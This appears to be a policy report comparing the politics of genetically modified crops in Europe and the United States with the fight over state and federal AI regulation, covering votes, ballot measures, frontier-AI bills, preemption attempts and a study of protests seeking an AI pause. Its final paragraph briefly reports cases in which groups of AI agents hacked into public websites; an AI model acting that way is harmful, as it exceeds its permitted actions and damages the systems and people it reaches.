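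The decisive votes in June 2026 were on amendments. At that stage, a text from the national governments becomes law unless a majority of all 720 members of Parliament, not just of those voting, rejects or amends it. The Socialists, Greens and Left proposed amendments to restore much of Parliament's 2024 position. None got the required 361 votes, although Meunier reported that some came close. The table compares one of these votes with an October vote on whether to object to renewing import approval for a GM soya.

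| Party group (for–against) | Amendment to the gene-editing law, June 2026 | Objection to GM soya, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 42–2 | 42–0 |
| Greens | 40–4 | 40–4 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 86–27 | 108–12 |
| Renew (liberal) | 11–59 | 38–35 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 9–143 | 43–118 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 21–57 | 60–13 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 17–61 | 65–13 |
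| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 22–2 | 24–0 |
| All members, including those in no group | 269–357 | 442–196 |

The June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). The October figures come from Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*, an AI-generated summary of official records. Votemap counted 31 votes on such objections since November 2024, and Parliament passed every objection. The left-wing groups and all three groups to the right of the EPP supported each one. These votes don't bind the Commission, so members can please voters who dislike GM food without affecting farmers who need the feed, but the votes still show that the old alliance against GM crops exists.

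Opposition to GM crops split over gene editing because much of the right accepted that gene-edited plants were different. Silvia Sardone, speaking for the Patriots in June, said her group still opposed GM crops but that the new techniques were "entirely different". In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, supporters of the law had changed how people defined the problem. They did not have to persuade anyone that the opposition of the 1990s had been mistaken, which might have been much harder. The Greens and the Left rejected the distinction, as did the small farmers. Europe of Sovereign Nations voted with the Greens and the Left for its own reasons. Inf'OGM reported that in an earlier vote on the law, the group had wanted each country to decide for itself.

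Country still affects how members vote, but apparently less than it did. In 2024, 32 of the 43 Polish members who voted opposed the proposal, though most of them sat in right-of-centre groups that supported it overall. In June 2026, among the ten large delegations that HowTheyVote.eu lists, support for the amendment ranged from 14% of Swedish members to 55% of German members. Across the party groups, it ranged from 5% to 95%. National averages would differ less in any case, because each delegation contains a mix of parties. Still, gene editing now divides the mainstream groups along fairly ordinary left-right lines, which GM crops never quite did.

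### A model for protests against AI?

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several protests against AI asked whether the European campaign showed how to win a US-led pause in AI development. The researcher read about GM crops for 70 to 80 hours, surveyed six historians who knew the subject, and spent about ten more hours on research into protest movements. The researcher was fairly confident about the GM history and less confident about the lessons for AI.

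The study found several reasons for AI protesters to be hopeful. A few dozen people could attract wide press coverage, as the GM protesters had. Surveys showed that many people were worried about AI and would support a pause. The GM protesters had also beaten a rich industry without any disaster to prove them right. Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep had shifted opinion on GM food although neither had any logical connection to it, so an AI protest movement might benefit from a shocking event that was not itself a catastrophe.

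The largest obstacle to an AI pause was a lack of allies in power. Greens and sympathetic Christian Democrats sat in European governments in the late 1990s, while hardly any politician in 2023 supported a pause. The study concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to win soon. It advised protesters to talk about injustice and name the companies responsible instead of quoting probabilities of extinction. It also advised them to ally with artists whose work the companies had used. It advised against sabotaging chip production but was open to disrupting AI conferences.

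A critic objected that no earlier protest movement had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important to national competitiveness. On this view, AI is more like the railways than GM crops, and protesters who copy the GM campaign could learn the wrong lessons. The researcher answered that companies' actual spending matters more than their capacity to spend. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which, according to the study, was at least comparable with AI lobbying at the time of the study.

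That answer is much weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are worth many times the roughly $30 billion and $5 billion cited in the study. The researcher had warned there that the comparison might soon change. The critic's point about geopolitics was strong even in 2023, and the researcher had acknowledged in the study that GM crops had limited geopolitical significance.

Others complained that the study presented a mistake as a model to follow, since most plant scientists think Europe regulated GM crops far too strictly. The researcher agreed with them about the regulation. The objection doesn't affect whether the tactics worked, but it suggests that they can work about equally well for good and bad causes.

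The two campaigns also differ in what counts as success. Europe's halt kept GM crops out of European fields while farmers in the United States, where the later dispute was mostly about food labels, planted more than 70 million hectares of them. That was a success for Europeans who wanted their own farms free of GM crops. A pause meant to stop anyone from losing control of a powerful AI system would fail if companies kept developing such systems elsewhere. The study argued in response that the United States has enough control over advanced chips to impose a temporary pause by itself, but European protesters never needed any government to do something that ambitious.

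## The dispute over labelling genetically modified food in the United States

While European governments were blocking GM crops, American farmers planted them with very little debate in Congress. Opponents later concentrated on food labels, and between 2012 and 2016 they fought the industry over labelling in ballot campaigns, state legislatures and finally Congress. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to make companies label GM food, but the two parties' voters hardly differed on whether it was safe to eat.

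### Regulation without a new law

The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (June 1986) is the basis of American policy on GM crops. The Reagan administration divided the new products among existing agencies, which would regulate them under laws that predated genetically engineered plants. The Department of Agriculture would oversee plants, the FDA food, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and many engineered microbes. The White House argued that using existing laws would protect the public sooner than passing a new one and give companies more certainty. It also doubted that a single law could cover products as different as drugs, foods and pesticides.

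Some of the old laws were a poor fit for genetically modified crops. The Agriculture Department relied on a 1957 law against plant pests, which applied because companies usually used bacteria or viruses to carry new genes into a plant. Peck (2013), in *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation?*, describes how Scotts Miracle-Gro instead made a weedkiller-tolerant bluegrass with a gene gun, which shoots DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. In July 2011 the department told Scotts it had no authority over the grass, so the company could sell it without review.

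Congress had considered a law specifically for the technology. In 1986 Don Fuqua, a Florida Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required a permit before anyone tested or released an engineered organism. A Republican and a Democrat sponsored a companion bill in the Senate, but neither chamber voted. An industry witness objected even to the bill's coordinating committee, comparing a body created by statute to a brick wall that is hard to take down. Another bill died in committee in 1990. Former congressional staff said Congress lost interest partly because the framework seemed to be working.

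Peck suspects that early regulation discouraged public debate that might have produced a law. That is plausible, but there was little debate to begin with. In a government survey from the mid-1980s, 63% of Americans had heard little or almost nothing about genetic engineering, although 77% agreed that its dangers called for strict regulation.

Monsanto had wanted federal rules. In a New York Times investigation, Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) reported that its executives thought government oversight would reassure the public. When the head of the EPA doubted that his agency should regulate field tests, the executives overcame his objections by warning of congressional hearings. A strategy paper from October 1986 proposed getting both parties to endorse biotechnology in their 1988 platforms.

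The company's next managers were less patient. In 1992 the first Bush administration announced that most GM foods would not need FDA approval. It also ruled out special labels, arguing that they might mislead shoppers into thinking something was wrong. Several FDA scientists had argued for more testing. Jeremy Rifkin, who later helped organize the left's opposition to cloning, called the decision "the turning point" and said that mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilize people.

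Cloning and stem cell research came from the same revolution in biology as GM crops, but Congress dealt with them separately. In *Promotion Versus Precaution*, Sheingate (2006) analysed congressional hearings and found that different uses of biotechnology came before different kinds of committee, involved different interest groups, and received different attention to their risks and benefits. In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, GM crops stayed in the farm policy subsystem while embryo research went into abortion politics. Farm-state members of both parties had reasons to support the crops.

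The framework has lasted 40 years. In January 2026, NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology and security, was still urging Congress to pass laws, including one creating an office to coordinate the agencies.

### Proposition 37

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods and stopped companies from marketing them as "natural". Support among voters fell from 61% in September to 44% in late October, while opposition rose from 25% to 42%, according to California Healthline's *Voter Support for Prop. 37 Dropping, New Poll Finds*. The measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%.

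Opponents of the measure spent $45.6 million and supporters spent $8.9 million (Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods*, 2012). Monsanto gave $8.1 million to the opposition and DuPont gave $5.4 million. The supporters' largest donors were the Organic Consumers Association, which gave $1.7 million, and Mercola.com, an alternative health business, which gave $1.1 million (Center for Health Journalism's *What's in a name?*). Voters told the Los Angeles Times that the opposition's television advertisements had influenced them. Food Safety News also blamed the supporters, saying they had written the measure poorly and had not explained it.

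The polls show a party gap, though a smaller one on the general idea of labelling than on the final vote.

| Support–opposition, in % | Democrats or Obama voters | Republicans or Romney voters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 37, September poll, by party | 66–19 | 49–35 |
| Proposition 37, vote reported after the election, by choice for president | 60–40 | 29–71 |
| Food labelling in general, after the election, by choice for president | 78–18 | 50–45 |

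The September figures come from Truthout's *Poll California Voters Overwhelmingly Support Ballot Initiative to Label GMO Foods*, and the others from Center for Food Safety's *Proposition 37, California Right to Know Initiative*, a survey for a group that supported labelling. The gap in support was 17 points between party members in September and 31 points between presidential voters on election day. Some of that growth may come from the change in the groups compared, and from undecided people making up their minds. But many Romney and Obama voters who liked labels in principle voted against this measure. Support for the measure was 21 points lower than support for labelling in general among Romney voters and 18 points lower among Obama voters, so the campaign seems to have reduced support by about the same amount on both sides.

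Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, compared results across California's precincts and found that support for Democrats was among the best predictors of support for Proposition 37. They estimated that a similar measure would win a majority only in Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington, DC. Precinct results cannot show how individuals voted, but these results agree with the survey.

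The labelling dispute did divide voters by party to some extent. In *Support for GMO Labeling a Left-Wing Phenomenon?*, the economist Jayson Lusk notes that people on the left and right can agree about how risky GM food is and still disagree about what the government should do, because the left is more willing to regulate business. A mandatory label set off this old disagreement about regulation without changing what either side thought of the food. In Jacobson and colleagues' scheme, this trigger comes from the choice of policy tool.

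### How Vermont got a national law

Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014. Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough nearby states passed similar ones. Vermont's law had no such condition and required companies to label genetically modified food on the package from July 1, 2016. Some large companies began doing so.

Food companies wanted preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. (Technology companies have since sought the same protection from state AI laws.) In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have blocked state labelling laws and left disclosure voluntary. Most food industry groups preferred that version, according to Meat+Poultry's *Senate passes GMO labeling bill*, but Senate Democrats blocked a similar bill in March 2016.

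The leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Republican Pat Roberts of Kansas and Democrat Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, then negotiated a compromise. Stabenow said too few Democrats would support a bill without some kind of mandatory disclosure. The industry accepted a national requirement to disclose GM ingredients, and in return no longer had to comply with Vermont's law or any other state's.

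It also got a much weaker requirement than Vermont's. Companies could choose between text, a symbol and a code for shoppers to scan with a phone. Small manufacturers could give a website or phone number instead, and very small ones and restaurants were exempt (Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016)). The requirement also exempted meat and dairy products from animals raised on GM feed, as Europe does, and foods such as pizza if they were mostly meat. Critics feared that companies would not have to disclose refined oils made from GM crops either. The Agriculture Department's lawyers replied that the department could include these oils when it wrote the detailed rules.

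| Vote on the 2016 disclosure law (for–against) | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | All members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 7 | 42–7 | 21–21 | 0–2 | 63–30 |
| House, July 14 | 205–36 | 101–81 | none | 306–117 |

The Senate figures come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 123* and the House figures from Agri-Pulse's *Historic GMO labeling compromise clears Congress* (2016). About 85% of voting House Republicans and 55% of Democrats supported the law. This 30-point gap is less than half the gap in the House's 2005 vote on stem cell funding. President Obama signed the law that month.

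The federal bill drew opposition from both left and right. Bernie Sanders called Vermont's law a triumph over companies like Monsanto, and other critics said that putting the information behind a code scanned by phone would hide it from shoppers. The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson warned that people too poor to own a smartphone could not read it. On the right, Heritage Action complained in *KEY VOTE* (2016) that the bill would take one state's bad law and impose a disclosure requirement on the whole country. The opponents could not unite behind an alternative because some wanted a stronger requirement and others wanted none.

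Unlike the two camps in the cloning dispute, the food industry needed a federal law. Once Vermont's law took effect, companies had to comply with it until Congress acted, and other states might have followed. Mike Conaway, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, preferred voluntary disclosure, but he explained the large majorities for the compromise by saying that "the clock ran to zero". Vermont, with about 0.2% of the country's population, had forced the industry to accept a mandatory rule it had resisted for years. The compromise also ended Vermont's stricter version after two weeks of votes in Congress.

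Defenders of the compromise also disagreed about what the problem was. Stabenow insisted on the Senate floor that labelling was "an information issue", not one of health and safety, while Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota told colleagues to "stop denying science". Both were Democrats, so a Democratic voter looking for a cue would have heard party leaders defending GM food as well as demanding labels for it.

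### Agreement about the food itself

National surveys from this period found little or no party gap on the safety of GM food. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found no statistically significant difference between the parties, or between liberals and conservatives, on whether it was safe to eat. In 2016 Pew found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. KQED's *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take on Food Issues* contrasted this with Pew's results on climate change, where liberal Democrats were much more likely than others to say humans were responsible.

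Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies "cultural cognition", the tendency to judge risks in a way that fits the values of one's own group, got similar results. In September 2012, during the Proposition 37 campaign, he asked 800 Americans to rate the seriousness of various risks from 0 to 7. He found no sign of a divide over GM food like the one over climate change, but warned that partisan campaigning could create one (Cultural Cognition Project (2012)). In the summer of 2013, he again found no political division in a sample of more than 1,500 people. He also tried a finer classification of people's cultural outlooks, in case party labels hid a division, but still found no meaningful one.

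The parties agreed, but public opinion was neither settled nor favourable. The share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health rose after 2016 and was 51% in October 2019, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy, 59% know very little* (2020).

### Why the gap was so small

One explanation is that people were not paying attention. In a survey from the mid-2000s that Peck cites, 53% of Americans said they had never had a conversation about GM food, and only 6% discussed it often. In another, 60% believed they had never eaten any, although nearly everyone had. A quarter of adults told Pew in 2016 that they were not sure whether GM food was safe. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have made it part of their political identity.

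Low attention can't fully explain the small partisan gap. Few voters knew much about embryonic stem cells in 2001 either, and people who know little about an issue tend to rely more on party cues. Low attention probably kept the gap small only because those cues were also weak or mixed. Republican administrations wrote the permissive rules of 1986 and 1992, and the Democratic administrations that followed largely kept them. In Congress, leading Democrats joined Republicans in supporting the compromise. A study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, fits this account. The researchers found that how much people knew about GM food, and how much they thought they knew, was related to how extreme their views were. They found no significant relationship of that kind for climate change, and suggested that people's attitudes on a polarized issue depend more on their group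 membership.

Distrust of companies may also have kept Republicans from automatically siding with business in defence of GM food. In a 2006 survey for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, 11% of Americans said they trusted biotechnology companies for information about the subject, and 14% trusted food manufacturers. Those figures are not broken down by party, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats were equally distrustful. The best indirect evidence that they were is a 2016 Pew survey in which half of Republicans and 60% of Democrats said organic food was healthier. Distrust has limits as a political force, since the companies' advertising helped to defeat Proposition 37 even though Californians disliked the companies.

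The lack of clear party cues is the most persuasive of the three explanations because it also explains why the gap was wider on regulation. Voters already knew roughly where their party stood on government rules for business, but they had no party position to follow on whether to eat the food.

### Distrust of food moves right

Since 2024, Republican voters have been hearing a new message about food from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer from a prominent Democratic family. Kennedy had taken part in lawsuits against Monsanto over glyphosate, the weedkiller that many GM crops are designed to tolerate. He ran for president as a Democrat and then as an independent before endorsing Donald Trump in August 2024, and he became health secretary in February 2025. His "Make America Healthy Again" movement brought complaints about pesticides, additives and processed food, once more common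 among environmentalists and organic shoppers, into a Republican administration.

The party has not fully adopted those complaints. In May 2025, a report from Kennedy's commission listed glyphosate among possible threats to children's health, and farm groups objected strongly. The strategy that followed in September proposed no new restrictions on pesticides. Republicans who trust Kennedy and Republicans who trust the farm lobby are therefore hearing conflicting messages from their own side. Democrats might also become more favourable to GM food in reaction to Kennedy, much as cues from Democrats made Republicans more sceptical of climate science in Merkley and Stecula's experiment.

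There seem to be no national figures by party from 2025 or 2026 that can be compared with Pew's from 2016, so it is unclear whether any of this has opened a party gap on GM food. Pew did record a rise in concern by 2019, but that was years before Kennedy joined Trump. A new gap could also be unfamiliar, with Republicans more worried than Democrats about the food but still less willing to regulate the companies that make it.

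## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

Jacobson and colleagues studied state legislatures, which had begun to regulate AI before Congress did, to learn how AI was becoming a partisan issue. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received replies from 129 legislators or their offices in 44 states. They also reviewed the hearings, testimony and votes behind four efforts to regulate AI between 2019 and 2022, one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado.

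States have since passed much more ambitious laws. President Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override them, but many Republican governors and legislators have resisted.

### What state legislators thought

| Share of state legislators, late 2021 to early 2022 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
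| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

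Legislators in the two parties gave similar answers about AI in general. Almost all (96%) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed about who should manage it. Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building AI expertise within government, and they gave much more weight to private companies' views. The parties differed most over the police and the military, which they had long disagreed about.

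Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and nobody answered from California or Texas, which later passed two of the most closely watched AI laws. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap between the parties needs to be roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the parties differed over policing and weapons, but weak evidence that they agreed about privacy.

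Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns in how each legislator's answers went together. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, separated legislators who stressed innovation from those who stressed ethics and regulation, and it had little to do with party. A second pattern, which accounted for 21%, was related to party. Legislators already disagreed about AI, but mostly within their own parties.

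### How an Idaho bill won every vote

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on AI in pretrial risk assessment, software that estimates whether an arrested person is likely to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges use the estimates when deciding whom to release before trial. The bill's sponsor was Greg Chaney, a Republican, whose first version required proof that such tools were free of bias and opened their data and documents to the public even if the maker called them trade secrets.

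In committee, supporters argued that the software could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that there was no such bias. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, also opposed the bill, for a reason one might expect from the left. He said that the bail system already kept people in jail because they were poor, and that risk assessment might help to replace it. He thought the bill would delay that reform over a problem that was only theoretical.

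Chaney and his allies then stopped trying to prove that the tools were biased and complained instead that nobody could see how the tools weighed each factor. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," Chaney told the committee. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested when a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They now had an example of software getting the state into trouble over an issue unrelated to crime or race.

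The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney then agreed to remove the requirement to prove that tools were unbiased but kept the requirement of public access, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

Both concern about secret algorithms and the bail industry's interests were behind the bill. Jeff Clayton, the head of a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft it and testified for it. Those companies make money when a defendant needs bail, so software that helps judges release people without bail threatens their business. Jacobson and colleagues think this kind of industry support matters for the party split, because Republicans who would normally resist regulation may accept it when an established local industry asks for it.

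### Why the agreement weakened

In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get the applicants' consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it carried no penalties.

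Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, while insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions. No academics testified. The next year Colorado passed a bill, in some ways tougher, that restricted how schools and the police could use facial recognition. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it.

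Race was therefore the most reliable source of division in these cases, and disclosure was the easiest thing to agree on. But the two parties may have supported disclosure for different reasons. A Democrat could vote for a notice requirement as a first step towards stronger rules, while a Republican could vote for it to prevent those rules, or because requiring notice implied that the state approved of the technology. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus". A Democratic representative in Illinois made the same complaint at the time, warning that notice alone might do nothing about discrimination and still give employers cover.

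Once legislators moved from requiring notices to imposing audits, duties and penalties, they had to settle the question they had put off. AI companies also became better at lobbying. Few of them had lobbied state legislatures in 2019, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, was nearly alone in opposing the Colorado bill. National leaders then began to signal their positions more clearly. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he wanted to talk about AI's opportunities instead.

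Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that became law. A bill that died in committee on a party-line vote would not be among their cases, so they probably make early AI politics look more cooperative than it was. The cases are better evidence of how legislators kept bills bipartisan than of how often they did.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, state legislators began writing laws about the most capable models themselves. The first major attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, have a way to shut the model down completely, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe such as mass deaths.

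Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9. The bill split Democrats. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto, among them Zoe Lofgren, who had defended research cloning in the House in 2001. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered the largest models, even those used for low-risk work, but not smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

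Newsom then asked a group of scholars, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, audits and special liability for catastrophes. Wiener had dropped the most contested provisions and kept disclosure, with support from academics, much as Chaney had done in Idaho.

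New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it that December. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

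The New York vote is some of the best evidence that a law about catastrophic risk doesn't have to divide the parties. But New York is only one state, and a minority party that cannot block a bill may vote for it without caring much about it.

### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado's Democratic legislature passed a broader law, covering AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or another important service. It required companies that make or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it reluctantly and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to June 2026.

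In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law the next month, before it had taken effect. The new version drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helped make a decision about them, and to explain decisions that go against them.

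Colorado's Democratic-controlled legislature gave up a rule about bias and kept one about disclosure, much as Idaho had in 2019. The pressure came from businesses, the governor and the courts as well as Republicans, so party conflict explains only part of the retreat.

### Laws in Republican states

Republican-led states have also regulated AI, usually by targeting a particular harm rather than the technology in general. In March 2024 Tennessee banned unauthorized AI imitations of a person's voice. The law, which protects the state's music industry, passed 93 to 0 in the House and 30 to 0 in the Senate. The same month, Utah passed a law requiring some businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.

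In Texas, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a broad bill with duties much like Colorado's. After businesses and conservative groups objected, he replaced it with a narrower one, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law forbids building or using AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, produce sexual images of children, or discriminate unlawfully, so a company whose system discriminates by accident does not break it.

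A 2026 bill in Utah tested party loyalty more directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who had worked at Google, introduced the bill, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. The White House told legislators that it was "categorically opposed", and the session ended without the bill passing. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and the pressure against the bill came from the party's national leaders.

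### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override the states was part of Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025 by 215 to 214, with no Democratic votes. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal rules. Supporters said fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

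The House vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, since members were also voting on taxes, health care and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

The opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the House version. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. They argued that states had the right to protect their citizens and had already begun to do so. Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, warned that it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Some Democrats broke with their party, including Polis, whose office said he generally supported a pause of several years on state laws.

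The Senate was using a special budget procedure, which lets a bill pass by a simple majority if its provisions concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funds. He also needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians and children. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting those groups. But the exemption did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said companies could use that wording to challenge almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day.

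On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

That vote exaggerates how united senators were. Cruz voted for the amendment even though he continued to support preemption. All 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, so four Republicans were enough to remove it, and once the other Republicans saw it would lose, they had little reason to defend it. The episode does show that a few Republicans were willing to break with their leaders over the moratorium, and that it was hard to defend in public without offering federal protections in exchange.

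### A second attempt, then an executive order

That November, Republican leaders again sought support for language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered putting it into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Governors Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, as did 36 attorneys general. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for it.

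Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules, and told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

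An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override one, as can a federal agency using power Congress gave it. Otherwise, a court must find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. DeSantis made this point before Trump signed the order. The privacy group EPIC has since fought every federal preemption move on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

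The order named Colorado's anti-discrimination act and suggested it might force AI models to give false answers. This fits what Jacobson and colleagues had found about race and fairness. An administration that wanted Republican support against state AI laws had good reason to cite that law rather than Tennessee's protection for singers or a law about chatbots and children. The Justice Department later targeted the same law when it joined the case against Colorado. Companies have also sued on their own, as xAI did in December 2025 over a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data.

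On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for legislation, in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens and to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. It also opposed creating a new federal regulator. The framework would have let states keep laws protecting children and general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and decide where data centres could be built. These exceptions addressed several of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium. They did little for people worried about catastrophic risks from frontier models, because state laws on those risks, like California's and New York's, regulate AI development.

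### Trading federal rules for preemption

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required federal audits of the largest developers twice a year.

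The draft was narrower than the 2025 moratorium in two ways. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the override applied to laws on developing AI, which seems to leave states free to regulate how employers or insurers use it. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) also noted that the federal duties fell on the developers of powerful models and left out most businesses that merely use AI. The draft thus avoided the hiring and lending questions on which Colorado's law had foundered.

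House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates joined them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The food industry got a similar deal on GM labels in 2016, when it accepted a weak national requirement to escape Vermont's stricter one. Trahan's colleagues evidently thought that blocking state AI laws was too much to concede.

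On July 23 Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill would give larger developers heavier duties, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors wrote in their summary that uniform national standards would avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, so the bill kept the aim of limiting the states.

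By September there were several federal proposals with sponsors from both parties.

| Proposal | Republican | Democrat | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Audit large developers and suspend state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Lori Trahan | Set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk |
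| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Require a "kill switch" that a person can activate |
| Senate Commerce talks | Ted Cruz | Amy Klobuchar | No agreed text by late September |

That month several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described a rush of cooperation the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and citing recent cases in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites.

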